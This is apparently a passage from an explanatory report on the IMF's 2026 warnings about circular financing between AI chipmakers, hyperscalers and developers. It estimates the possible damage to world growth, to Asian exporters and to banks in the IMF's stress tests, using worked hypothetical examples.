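Stan describes the IMF's 14 deals as publicly disclosed, and all date from 2023 or later. Neither Stan nor Vamvakidis and Wu says how else staff chose them. The 14 could be the largest deals or just the best documented, so the totals are best read as a minimum for the industry.

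There are more than 14 circular deals. Frost and colleagues examined 1,246 AI companies and found 972 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which one had invested in another. In about 16 percent of the deals between AI companies, accounting for 46 percent of their value, the investor also traded with the company it was funding, so circular deals tend to be much larger than others. More than half of all the money invested in AI companies came from other AI companies.

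The 46 percent figure probably overstates how much of the money is circular. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion funding round and also sells to the company, Frost and colleagues count the whole $10 billion, because their data don't show how much each investor contributed. They also count a relationship as circular if the two companies traded at any time in the five years, even if the trade had nothing to do with the investment. The IMF's definition is narrower, since the investors in its 14 deals received specific promises of revenue.

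Stan reports that the companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the $650 billion of debt in the IMF's review. It is less clear who owes the other $330 billion. Suppliers, or separate companies that build data centres and lease them out, may owe some of it.

The companies receiving the money have therefore raised about $620 billion in equity and their own debt, against $1.4 trillion of promised orders. If they spent all of it on those orders, they would still need another $780 billion. If the other $330 billion of debt also went towards the orders, the gap would be $450 billion. The actual gap must be larger, because developers also have to pay staff and other costs. Most of these promises therefore depend on revenue that the companies haven't earned yet or on investors who haven't yet agreed to pay.

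A handful of companies hold most of the financing and have made most of the promises, so the $1.4 trillion is far less diversified than it might appear from the 14 separate contracts. If three suppliers had each signed the hypothetical deal with the same developer, each might think its $10 billion stake manageable. But the developer would have promised $150 billion of purchases in total, and its failure would hit all three suppliers at once.

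Outsiders can't easily check for such overlaps. The BIS report quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable* describes the terms of circular deals as "typically poorly disclosed" and warns that companies may pledge the same asset several times. If a developer pledged the same $20 billion worth of chips to two lenders for loans of $15 billion each, each lender would believe its loan was safe, but together they would have lent $10 billion more than the chips were worth.

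### Wrong-way risk, followed to the customer's failure

IMF staff call the main danger in these deals wrong-way risk, a term from derivatives trading. According to the trade article *Beware the pitfalls of right- and wrong-way risk*, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body, uses the term for cases in which a firm's exposure to another is "adversely correlated" with the other's credit quality. For example, if a bank buys insurance against a collapse in the oil price from an oil producer, the producer will owe the bank the most when it is least able to pay.

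IMF staff use the term a little more loosely, because a chipmaker's stake in a developer doesn't grow as the developer weakens. But the stake and the chipmaker's expected sales depend on the same company, so they lose value together. If they depended on two unrelated companies, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, the chipmaker would have a 1 percent chance of losing both. When they depend on one company, that chance is 10 percent, although the average loss is the same.

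At a press briefing, Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called the problem a "triple whammy", Stan reports from CNBC. Wu presumably meant the three effects described in the blog post with Vamvakidis. If a company that has received such funding gets into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts drop, the investments in it lose value, and the debt behind the deal becomes riskier.

Suppose the developer in the invented deal earns less revenue than expected and fails after two years. It raised $30 billion, spent $20 billion on chips, and used the other $10 billion to cover the rest of its losses. The lenders seize the chips and sell them for $8 billion.

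| Who loses | What is lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its shares in the developer | $10 billion |
| Lenders | The $20 billion loan, less $8 billion from selling the chips | $12 billion |
| Chipmaker | Profit it expected on three more years of orders | $18 billion |

The first two losses total $22 billion, which is the $30 billion the developer raised minus the $8 billion the chips sold for. This is money that people paid in. The $18 billion is instead profit that the chipmaker expected but never received. The table leaves out the developer's founders and earlier investors, who would also lose their shares.

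The contract's $50 billion value is a poor guide to the damage, because the developer had already paid for $20 billion of chips and the chipmaker saves the $12 billion it would have spent on making the rest. By the same reasoning, the IMF's $1.4 trillion is not an estimate of what investors could lose. Adding the fall in the chipmaker's share price to the losses in the table would count the same losses twice, since the price falls because the stake is worthless and the future profit has gone.

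But the company's market value could fall by much more than $28 billion. If investors had assumed that the orders would continue indefinitely and paid 20 times the yearly profit of $6 billion, they had valued this one customer at $120 billion. Most of the losses from circular deals can therefore come from falling share prices, because investors may have priced in decades of sales when only a few years were promised.

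The chipmaker still comes out $2 billion ahead in cash, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $8 billion to make the chips, then sold the chips for $20 billion. It would have broken even if the developer had bought only about $17 billion of chips before failing. The lenders don't earn a profit on the chips that could offset their losses. If the chipmaker had made the loan itself, it would have suffered all three losses and ended up $10 billion out of pocket.

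Tom's Hardware notes that in theory the failure of a weaker AI company would hurt only its own investors. With circular financing, however, those investors include some of the industry's strongest companies, whose shares are in almost every index fund.

*The AI investment race*, a working paper by economists at the BIS, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions and commit too much money to get ahead of their rivals. In the model, committing early through debt and circular financing makes a bust more likely, and one company's failure can spread to others, especially if the network of deals is concentrated. These results depend partly on the assumption that only a few companies can win. If many AI developers can be profitable, companies have less reason to overspend.

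### Georgieva's estimate of $1 trillion

In a speech on 7 October, Georgieva listed the AI investment boom among the threats to the world economy, alongside high energy prices and record public debt, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks threaten global growth* (2026). She was more specific about AI financing on 15 October, when she warned that in a severe case a correction could spread through the circular deals between hyperscalers and AI developers, and that losses could reach investors around the world because many own AI assets in other countries.

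A month later, Georgieva spoke to CNBC at a summit in the Philippines. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026) reports that the IMF then estimated circular financing among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

Georgieva's $1 trillion and the October report's $1.4 trillion measure different things. The $1 trillion is the money that investors and lenders provided, while the $1.4 trillion is the revenue that the funded companies promised to their suppliers. The October figure comparable to Georgieva's is $950 billion, made up of $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, a debt share of 68 percent. She was therefore probably using the same review, either rounding up the total or adding a few newer deals. The difference between $1.4 trillion and $1 trillion does not show a decline, and adding the two would count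 some of the same dollars twice, first as funding and again as revenue for suppliers.

Georgieva called the total relatively small but fast-growing. It is less than 1 percent of a year's world output, so even a complete loss would be bearable if it were spread widely. She was more concerned about growth. She described the world economy as "standing on one leg", meaning AI, and said a sudden withdrawal of money from the industry could weaken growth and endanger financial stability.

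She also argued that share prices had run ahead of what AI had so far demonstrated, a more direct claim than any in Vamvakidis and Wu's post. But she didn't think recent swings in share prices were large enough to threaten the world economy.

Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimates that a pullback in Nvidia's financing could remove $50 billion or more from the system, according to EconoTimes. That is about 7 percent of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned for 2026. Losing it would hurt the weaker companies that rely on Nvidia's money, but would not by itself end the boom.

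### Is this just ordinary vendor finance?

Suppliers have long financed their customers. A carmaker does this when it lends a buyer the price of a car, and few people regard its sales as fake. DW quotes investors who see the AI deals in a similar way, as a way to reach more customers and speed up the adoption of AI. UBS took this side in October 2025. Its *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* described the deals as significant but not overwhelming, and the bank did not expect a repeat of past technology bubbles. The deals have grown since, so the bank's judgment of their scale is out of date, though its reasoning may still be sound.

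Frost and colleagues give a good economic reason for such deals. A chipmaker can see how heavily a developer uses its chips and how fast the developer is growing, which a bank can't easily find out, so the chipmaker may be right to fund a young company that a bank would turn away. The developer secures chips that are hard to get.

The weakness in this argument is that the supplier also profits from the sale. The chipmaker in the example made money even though its customer went bankrupt, so it could afford to fund companies that a careful outside investor would refuse. Its investment is some evidence that it expects the developer to keep buying for a couple of years, but much weaker evidence that the developer will ever repay its lenders.

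The best-known precedent is from the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers lent money to their customers, as the technology website Built In notes. Many of these customers were young telephone companies that went bankrupt after 2000, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders.

The best point in the defence is that demand for AI is much stronger than demand for those networks was. If one developer fails while chips are scarce, its customers move to a rival, which then needs more chips. The chipmaker can sell that rival the $30 billion of chips the failed developer no longer wants. In the example, the $18 billion of lost profit would disappear from the table, and the lenders would probably get more than $8 billion for the chips they had seized. The chipmakers' full order books make this plausible, although some of those orders come from companies the suppliers funded.

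Circular deals can survive the failure of one badly run company, as their defenders say, but the IMF is worried about a fall in the whole industry's profits. If AI as a whole fell short of expectations, every developer would want fewer chips, nobody would take over the cancelled orders, and lenders would all be trying to sell used chips at once.

The defence is also stronger if the developers can pay for more of the promised spending from their own revenue. If the $1.4 trillion is due evenly over seven years, they would owe $200 billion a year, about twice the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Their revenue has been growing fast enough that it could reach that amount, but they also have other costs, and the payments may be due earlier or later.

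A shortfall would be much less dangerous if the funding came from shareholders. If the developer in the example had raised all $30 billion by selling shares, it would have had no interest to pay and no lender to seize its chips. It could have cut its spending and tried to renegotiate its orders, and the shareholders would have borne the losses. About two-thirds of the money in the IMF's review is debt, so many of the companies may not have those options.

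## How the IMF estimates the damage to growth worldwide

In a scenario the IMF published in October 2026, a sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices would reduce world gross domestic product (GDP) in 2028 by 1.1 percent relative to the IMF's forecast, and American GDP by 1.8 percent. *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (posttoday, 2026), a Thai news report, gives these figures. World GDP is about $120 trillion, so a 1.1 percent loss is about $1.3 trillion, roughly the GDP of the Netherlands.

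The scenario seems to come from the World Economic Outlook, not the GFSR. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes it as part of the IMF's autumn forecast. The IMF stressed that it was not predicting a bust, and did not say which scenario was most likely.

The GFSR describes a similar chain of events. According to International Finance News, IMF staff think a reassessment of AI could lead to much lower investment, a fall in share prices and tighter financial conditions, and that the effects could spread around the world. Each of these changes separately reduces output.

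### What households stop buying

When share prices fall, households that own shares become poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Few of these households have to sell anything, but someone whose retirement account has shrunk by $50,000 may keep an old car for another two years, and the car dealer loses a sale.

The effect of share prices on spending is hard to measure, because share prices often fall when the economy is already weakening and households would have spent less anyway. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek addressed this problem in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing parts of the United States where residents own many shares with parts where they own few. When the market rose, employment and pay in local businesses such as shops and restaurants grew more where residents owned more shares. They concluded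 that an extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by about 3.2 cents a year.

If American households have $200 trillion of assets, a round figure, and 30 percent of that is in shares, the IMF's October 2025 estimate, they own $60 trillion of shares. The table applies the 3.2 cents to three falls in share prices and compares the results with American output of about $32 trillion a year.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending lost per year | Share of American output |
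|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 percent (the Magnificent 7 fall by 30 percent, others don't change) | $6.3 trillion | $200 billion | 0.6 percent |
| 17 percent (the others also fall by 10 percent) | $10.2 trillion | $330 billion | 1.0 percent |
| 50 percent | $30 trillion | $960 billion | 3.0 percent |

Three cents on the dollar is a small response, probably because most shares belong to well-off people who don't need to sell them to buy groceries. It adds up to a lot only because households own so many shares, and the loss recurs every year that prices stay low.

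The table leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, so part of the damage falls on other countries. But a waiter who loses shifts also spends less, which hurts other businesses. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent rise in share prices increases total American pay by at least 1.7 percent after two years if the central bank doesn't raise interest rates. If a fall works the same way in reverse, the total effect could be larger than the table shows.

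Growth can slow even if share prices don't fall. Vamvakidis said when presenting the GFSR that AI-related assets now support the world economy through the wealth effect, according to International Finance News. If $60 trillion of shares gains 15 percent in a year, households are $9 trillion richer and spend about $290 billion more, which adds almost 1 percent to American output. If prices then stay flat for a year, that boost to growth disappears.

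### Cancelled data centres and dearer loans

Companies cut investment in a correction partly because they can raise less money by selling shares, and partly because the news that lowered share prices also makes new projects look less profitable. For AI, the second reason is probably more important, because a hyperscaler that learns its customers want less computing power would build less even if its share price hadn't fallen.

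AI investment is large enough to affect the whole American economy. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, 凤凰网 reports. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on building its railways, its electricity grid or the internet.

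If this spending fell by a third, investment would drop by 1.2 percent of American GDP. American output would fall by less, because much of the equipment is imported. If imported chips and other equipment made up half the cost of a data centre, for example, the cut would reduce American output by 0.6 percent, and foreign suppliers would lose an equal amount in sales.

Together with the 1 percent from the wealth effect, that makes 1.6 percent, not far below the 1.8 percent in the IMF's scenario. The match is partly luck, since press accounts don't give the price fall or investment cut that IMF staff assumed. But it suggests that 1.8 percent is a reasonable figure for a serious correction, even without a financial collapse.

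Higher borrowing costs extend the damage to companies that have nothing to do with AI. A food company, for example, might have the chance to build a factory that earns 7 percent a year. It can borrow at 6 percent, which is a government bond yield of 4.5 percent plus a credit spread of 1.5 percentage points. After a market fall, frightened lenders demand a spread of 4 points. Even if the government bond yield drops to 4 percent, the loan now costs 8 percent, more than the factory would earn, so the company doesn't build it. Banks that have taken losses may also refuse to lend at any interest rate.

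In that example, the lower government bond yield offsets part of the wider spread. This often happens when investors sell shares and move to safer assets. According to posttoday, they did so in early November 2026, when technology shares fell sharply after the Democratic Party won the American midterm elections, which raised fears of stricter AI rules and slower data centre construction.

Central banks can help further by cutting interest rates, but inflation makes this harder in 2026 than in most downturns. A day after the sell-off, Georgieva said in Washington that central banks should consider a possible AI slowdown when deciding how to fight inflation. According to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026), she also said that AI spending was adding to concerns about inflation. An AI bust would therefore remove one source of rising prices and give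 central banks some room to cut rates, though it would do little about expensive oil.

### The October 2026 scenarios

The IMF set out three possible futures for AI, which 凤凰网 summarises. In the best one, widespread use of AI makes workers more productive, and the world economy grows strongly with modest inflation. In the second, AI works as well as its makers promise, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, and growth weakens for a while before productivity improves.

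In the third scenario, a bust, investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

The two press accounts give different figures for the bust's effect in 2028. 凤凰网 reports that world growth would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, while posttoday reports that output would be 1.1 percent lower. Both could be right, since growth is the change in output over a year and not its level. If the boom first left output 0.2 percent above the forecast in 2027, a cut of 1.3 points in growth the next year would leave it about 1.1 percent below the forecast. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts the scenarios' effects on the level of GDP, which fits posttoday's wording. But this explanation is only a guess, because "up to 1.3" could also refer to the worst of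 several results.

A loss of that size would slow the world economy severely but not shrink it. The IMF expects growth of 3.4 percent in 2027, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, Reuters, 2026). If growth would otherwise be the same in 2028, a cut of 1.3 percentage points would reduce it to 2.1 percent. The world economy has grown by less than 2 percent in only a few years since 1970, including 2009 and 2020.

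In the IMF's scenario, the United States loses 1.8 percent of its output and the world loses 1.1 percent, which implies losses in other countries too. The United States produces about 15 percent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, as the IMF does in its main growth figures. The American loss therefore accounts for less than 0.3 percentage points of the world's 1.1, and other countries must lose about 1 percent of their output on average. Without the price adjustment, the American share is about 27 percent and the average loss elsewhere is a little over 0.8 percent. Either way, the scenario is a worldwide slump in which losses outside the United States average roughly half the American loss.

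IMF staff measure these losses against the IMF's normal forecast, which already includes an orderly slowdown in AI spending. They assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. Compared with a forecast in which the boom continues at its 2026 pace, the loss from a bust would be more than 1.1 percent.

IMF staff have run earlier scenarios of this kind on the G20 Model, a set of equations for spending, prices, interest rates and trade in the world's largest economies. They run it with normal assumptions, then change a few inputs, such as share prices or expected productivity, and let the effects pass from country to country. The difference between the two runs is the estimated damage. Press accounts don't say whether staff used the same model in October 2026. The accounts also give separate output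 figures only for the world and the United States, and only for 2028, which doesn't show how quickly the losses would build up or fade.

### Larger losses than in earlier scenarios

A year earlier, the IMF estimated much less damage from an AI correction. Its October 2025 World Economic Outlook included a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter financial conditions reduced world growth by 0.4 percent compared with the forecast. The IMF's January blog post, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), repeats that figure and warns that losses could be larger if technology investment fell more sharply, productivity disappointed and share prices dropped further. It also estimates that output in the United States and the world could be 0.3 percent higher in 2026 if AI began to deliver on its promises.

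In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) added a less obvious way for investment to fall. Investors might decide that competition will keep AI companies from charging much more than their costs. Investment could then decline and markets could fall abruptly, even if AI made the economy more productive. The executive summary gives no figure for this risk.

| Date | What staff considered | Effect compared with the forecast |
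|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | World growth 0.4 percent lower |
| January 2026 | AI raises productivity early | World and American output 0.3 percent higher in 2026 |
| April 2026 | Lower expected AI profits, even with productivity gains | No figure in the summary |
| October 2026 | Sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices | World output 1.1 percent lower and American output 1.8 percent lower in 2028 |

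The estimate rose from 0.4 to 1.1 percent because the newer scenario is more severe by design and its figure covers all the output lost by 2028, not one year's growth. If growth were 0.4 points lower for two years in a row, output would end up about 0.8 percent lower, which is much closer to the new estimate. The rise doesn't mean that the IMF thinks a bust has become more likely.

A cut in technology companies' investment would also do more damage now than in 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent 84 percent more on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A 30 percent cut from the 2026 level would remove about $63 billion a quarter from the economy, compared with about $34 billion from the 2025 level.

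### Growth-at-risk

The scenarios describe a bad outcome without giving its probability. IMF staff have another measure, growth-at-risk, which attaches a probability to bad outcomes without describing their cause. It is usually the rate of growth that the economy has only a 5 percent chance of falling below, given current financial conditions:

Pr(growth over the next year < growth-at-risk) = 0.05

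If growth-at-risk is 1 percent, staff estimate that growth would fall below 1 percent in about five of every 100 years that began with similar conditions. The figure is the upper limit for growth in those five years, so their average would be lower.

Staff estimate it from history with a technique called quantile regression. An ordinary regression relates financial conditions to average growth. A quantile regression can relate them to the bottom 5 percent of outcomes instead, and the two often behave very differently. Suppose F is an index of financial conditions that is zero in normal times, positive when money is tight and negative when it is easy. Past data might give these two equations:

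Middle outcome = 3.2 − 0.2F

Growth-at-risk = 1.5 − 1.0F

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the middle outcome is growth of 3.3 percent and growth-at-risk is 2 percent when money is easy and F is −0.5. If a market fall pushes F up to 1, the middle outcome slips only to 3 percent, but growth-at-risk drops to 0.5 percent. The IMF uses growth-at-risk because a market shock can make the worst outcomes much worse while barely changing the main forecast.

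The box "Financial Conditions: Scenarios and Consequences" appears in the IMF's April 2026 GFSR, which centers on the war in the Middle East. The box's scenarios predate the October warning about AI and much of the hyperscalers' borrowing.

Neither International Finance News nor 耿 and 刘 give a growth-at-risk figure from the October 2026 GFSR. A reading from 2025 or April 2026 would be a poor substitute because the measure depends on financial conditions at the time. The public discussion of the AI warning therefore doesn't include a probability for the estimated 1.1 percent loss, and it would be wrong to describe that loss as the IMF's worst case or as a 1-in-20 event.

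A current estimate of growth-at-risk might also be too reassuring. Financial conditions were fairly loose in October, and in the equations above, loose conditions improve growth-at-risk for the coming year. But they also encourage the borrowing that makes a later fall worse. An estimate for growth two or three years ahead would be more useful for judging the AI boom.

### Why Asia would suffer most outside the United States

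According to International Finance News, an AI correction would probably hurt Asia more than any other region outside the United States, while the effects on Britain and the euro area might be relatively small. The main reason is that Asian companies make most of the chips, memory and other equipment that American companies put into data centres, so they would produce less if American companies cancelled orders.

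Asian economies now depend heavily on these orders. South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to figures from the data company CEIC reported by 凤凰网. The export boom hides weak consumer spending and other domestic problems. Lawder reports that the IMF raised its growth forecasts especially for suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and, outside Asia, Mexico. These upgrades would be among the first to disappear in a bust.

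A country's exports of AI equipment might be worth 10 percent of its GDP, with local workers and companies producing 60 percent of that value and imported parts making up the rest. If these exports fall by 30 percent, the country loses 10 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent of its GDP. If the exports were worth only 1 percent of GDP, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent. The countries that make the imported parts also lose sales.

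The suppliers would struggle to find other buyers. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reports. If American companies stopped buying, China could replace only some of that demand, particularly since the American government restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Fewer economies could now make up for a slump among the AI suppliers, because 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of world growth in October, compared with 54 in April.

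Asian households would lose wealth from their own markets as well as from the American one. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix make up a large part of the Taiwanese and South Korean share indexes. Europe also has important suppliers, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, but AI equipment is a much smaller part of its exports.

Britain and the euro area are more exposed through the assets they own. Vamvakidis said the rest of the world's exposure to American assets, especially those related to AI, was the highest ever. Pension funds, insurers and savers in many countries have bought American shares, often through index funds, and have made large gains.

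Despite this record exposure, losses on American shares would probably reduce spending abroad only slightly. If foreigners own $20 trillion of American shares, a 17 percent fall would cost them $3.4 trillion. If they then cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, as Americans seem to, spending outside the United States would fall by about $110 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of those countries' output. The effect might be even smaller, since a pension fund's members may hardly notice the loss. So if other countries lose close to 1 percent of output in the IMF's scenario, most of that must come from trade, lower investment and tighter credit.

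Foreign investors could still lose more than Americans, because the bust in the IMF's scenario includes a weaker dollar. When a dollar is worth 80 pence, a British saver's $100 of American shares is worth £80. If the shares fall by 17 percent, to $83, and the dollar falls by 10 percent, to 72 pence, the saver has about £60, a loss of 25 percent.

In many past crises the dollar rose as investors looked for safety, which reduced such losses. Investors are now less confident that it would rise again. In October 2025, IMF staff noted that investors outside the United States were increasingly protecting themselves against a weaker dollar, usually with contracts that fix an exchange rate in advance. A British saver with that protection would lose about 17 percent, the same as an American.

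### Which way the estimates are likely to be wrong

The main reason to think the IMF's estimate is too low for a severe crash is that economic models of this kind use average households and companies. A neocloud that can't pay its debts doesn't show up in the average for an industry that is still profitable, but its default could frighten lenders across that industry. Circular financing deals are equally hard to include. Many models also treat a 30 percent fall as roughly three times as bad as a 10 percent fall, although forced selling and bank losses can make a fall suddenly worse once it passes a certain size.

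Growth-at-risk captures some of these effects because the historical data include crises, but it captures only those that have occurred before. No earlier boom combined such a concentrated share market with $1.4 trillion of promises between companies in the same industry.

The estimate can also be too low if it assumes too much help from central banks and governments. With global inflation at 4.7 percent, staff understate the damage if they let interest rates fall freely in the model. 耿 and 刘 report that IMF staff see little room for government support, so governments may also be unable to spend their way out of a slump as they did in 2009 and 2020.

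Other omissions make the losses look too large. Data centres compete with the rest of the economy for electricity, construction workers and loans. If hyperscalers build less, house builders can hire electricians more easily and factories may pay less for power. The January blog post describes such a shift of workers and capital as costly. It would also take time because, although an electrician can move to another building site within weeks, a chip factory can't easily make anything else. The benefits would therefore come too late to prevent a slump, but they should shorten it.

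The IMF's estimate could overstate the damage most if AI becomes too cheap to earn its makers enough. The bust scenario covers both this case and AI that disappoints, and its single figure for 2028 doesn't distinguish between them. If AI fails, the world also loses the productivity gains that the IMF had counted on. If AI is merely unprofitable, its users keep those gains, and output could recover quickly and then pass the original forecast. AI prices have been falling fast and demand has stayed strong, so cheap AI seems more likely than failed AI. In that case, 1.1 percent would probably overstate the lasting damage.

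## What the IMF's stress test says about banks

In the IMF's October 2026 stress test, banks as a group had enough capital to withstand a severe slump, but banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended below regulatory limits. Vamvakidis and Wu put the figure a year earlier at 18 percent. IMF staff combined an AI-led correction with an energy shock and a rise in inflation and bond yields, so the 22 percent figure does not isolate the effect of an AI crash on banks.

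In a stress test, economists assume a set of bad events, estimate each bank's losses, and check how much capital it would have left. The result matters to borrowers because a bank short of capital usually lends less.

### Capital, and what makes a bank "weak"

A bank's capital is the money it doesn't have to repay, mainly what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so depositors are safe until it runs out. The strictest widely used measure of capital is Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1.

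The capital ratio divides this money by the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. A $100 loan to an ordinary company might count as $100, a $100 loan with good collateral as $20, and a government bond as zero.

In the IMF's October 2025 test, a bank counted as weak if its CET1 ratio fell below 7 percent, which is the international minimum of 4.5 percent plus a buffer of 2.5 percentage points. The threshold was higher for the world's most important banks, which must hold an additional buffer. For 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu refer only to "regulatory limits", which presumably means the same thresholds.

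A weak bank in this sense has used up part of its buffer but has not failed. Regulators would restrict its dividends and bonuses until it rebuilt its capital. Banks that fell below the 4.5 percent minimum in the 2025 test held about 1 percent of global banking assets, and none was among the world's most important banks. Restoring them to the minimum would have taken $25 billion.

### How a slump becomes a loss

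The 2025 test covered 669 banks in 29 countries, which held 74 percent of the world's banking assets. IMF staff assumed paths for economic growth, unemployment, interest rates and corporate bond spreads, then estimated how each path would affect the banks' income and losses through 2027. When unemployment rises and sales fall, more households and companies default on their loans. Banks' bonds lose value when yields rise, so banks can borrow less against them.

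Banks also keep earning money during a slump. In the 2025 scenario, net interest income (what banks earn on loans and bonds minus what they pay for deposits and other funding) added 11.5 percentage points to the average capital ratio, and fees added 1.8. Operating costs subtracted 6.8 points and loan losses 4.8. Because earnings absorbed most of the damage, the average ratio fell only from 13 to 12.3 percent after tax, dividends and some smaller items.

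Some banks earn less or lose more than the average. The table shows a hypothetical bank with $20 billion of loans to neoclouds and data centre owners. A quarter of these borrowers default, and the bank recovers 40 cents on the dollar, so it loses $3 billion. It also owns about $70 billion of ten-year government bonds, which lose about 15 percent of their value when yields rise from 4 to 6 percent.

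| What happens over three years | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 billion | $500 billion | 12.0 percent |
| The bank earns $25 billion before losses | $85 billion | $500 billion | 17.0 percent |
| It loses $37 billion on ordinary loans | $48 billion | $500 billion | 9.6 percent |
| It loses $3 billion on AI loans | $45 billion | $500 billion | 9.0 percent |
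| Its bonds lose $10 billion | $35 billion | $500 billion | 7.0 percent |
| Its remaining loans become riskier | $35 billion | $520 billion | 6.7 percent |

The bank is still solvent, with $35 billion to absorb further losses. But it needs $36.4 billion to reach 7 percent, so it is $1.4 billion short. It could sell new shares, though few investors want bank shares in a slump. Otherwise it can shrink its risk-weighted assets to $500 billion, which means lending $20 billion less to ordinary companies, about 14 times the shortfall.

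### The October 2026 scenario

Yicai describes the 2026 scenario as an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led market correction. Hedgeweek, relaying Reuters, calls it a hypothetical downturn with an AI slowdown and instability in the bond market. Neither outlet reports how far IMF staff assumed share prices would fall, and Vamvakidis and Wu don't either. It therefore isn't clear whether the 22 percent figure is based on a moderate correction of, say, 20 percent or a crash of 50 percent.

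Banks own few shares compared with households and investment funds, so a correction would affect most banks indirectly. Companies would raise less money and pay banks less in fees for arranging it. Some borrowers in the AI industry and some investors who had borrowed to buy shares would default. If the correction caused a recession, banks would also lose money on ordinary loans.

The invented bank illustrates why the test results don't show how much of the damage AI caused. Without the $3 billion loss on AI loans, the bank would have ended with a ratio of 7.3 percent and would not have counted as weak. But the bond losses reduced the ratio more, since without them it would have ended at 8.7 percent. AI may also be responsible for some of the $37 billion lost on ordinary loans, if the fall in share prices helped to cause the recession. To isolate the effect of AI, staff would have to run the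 test with and without the correction and compare the results.

Some effects would reverse in a pure AI crash. Bond yields rise in the combined scenario, but they often fall when investors flee shares. The bank's bonds would then gain value instead of losing it, though the bank would earn less on new loans if long-term interest rates fell.

In 2025, 17 banks fell below the line even under the IMF's normal forecast for the world economy, compared with 82 in the adverse scenario. Of those 82, 50 were in advanced economies and 25 in China. Capital fell more in the euro area than in the United States because losses at euro area banks rise more when growth slows, unemployment increases or long-term rates go up. So the weak banks in 2025 were not mainly lenders to Silicon Valley.

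### Comparing 22 percent with 18 percent

The rise from 18 to 22 percent is a poor measure of whether banks have become more fragile, because staff tested them against different events each time. The 2025 scenario centred on geopolitical turmoil and disrupted supply chains. Tariffs rose by 10 percent, central banks raised interest rates by one percentage point in the first year, and term premiums jumped by 3 to 5 points. The annex to the 2025 report charts six variables in that scenario, and share prices are not among them.

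Both scenarios combine high inflation, rising yields and a slump, so the comparison has some value. But the share of weak banks could have risen because the 2026 shocks were harsher, because some banks began with less capital, or because their loans had become riskier. Vamvakidis and Wu do not separate these causes.

The results depend on which interest rates rise, as well as on the size of the shock. In 2025, IMF staff assumed that long-term rates would at first rise more than short-term ones. Banks mostly borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones, so in this scenario their income rose by more than their extra losses on loans and bonds. They would have gained less if short-term rates had risen just as much.

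The share of assets held by weak banks can also jump when a single large bank falls just below the limit. If the tested banks hold about $150 trillion of assets, 4 percent of that is $6 trillion, roughly the size of one of China's largest banks. If that bank's ratio slipped from just above the limit to just below it, the share would rise by 4 percentage points even if every other bank were as strong as before.

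The 2026 figure is more reassuring when compared with October 2023, when banks with almost a third of global banking assets were weak under a similarly severe shock. That share fell in 2025, mostly because of higher capital, and in 2026 it is still well below the 2023 level. But most of the banks that were weak in 2025 had also been weak in 2023, so the same banks seem to stay near the limit from one test to the next.

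The World Socialist Web Site objects to the IMF's description of the weak banks as "pockets of weakness", because they hold more than a fifth of the world's banking assets. The criticism of the wording is fair, since a cut in lending by banks with that share of assets would affect many people besides their own customers. But the objection would be much stronger if these banks had lost all their capital, and the 2025 results suggest that very few would.

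American regulators reported a better result in June, when all 32 large banks in the Federal Reserve's own test passed despite $708 billion of losses in a hypothetical property slump (Daly, 2026, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*). The two results don't conflict, because the Federal Reserve checks whether banks stay above the minimum of 4.5 percent. A bank that ended at 6 percent would pass its test but still count as weak in the IMF's. The American test also leaves out thousands of smaller banks.

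### Bank loans to nonbanks

The biggest gap in a test of banks is probably their lending to nonbanks, such as private credit funds, private equity funds and hedge funds. Private credit funds finance part of the AI data centre boom, so a bank that lends to them can lose money on data centres it never lent to directly.

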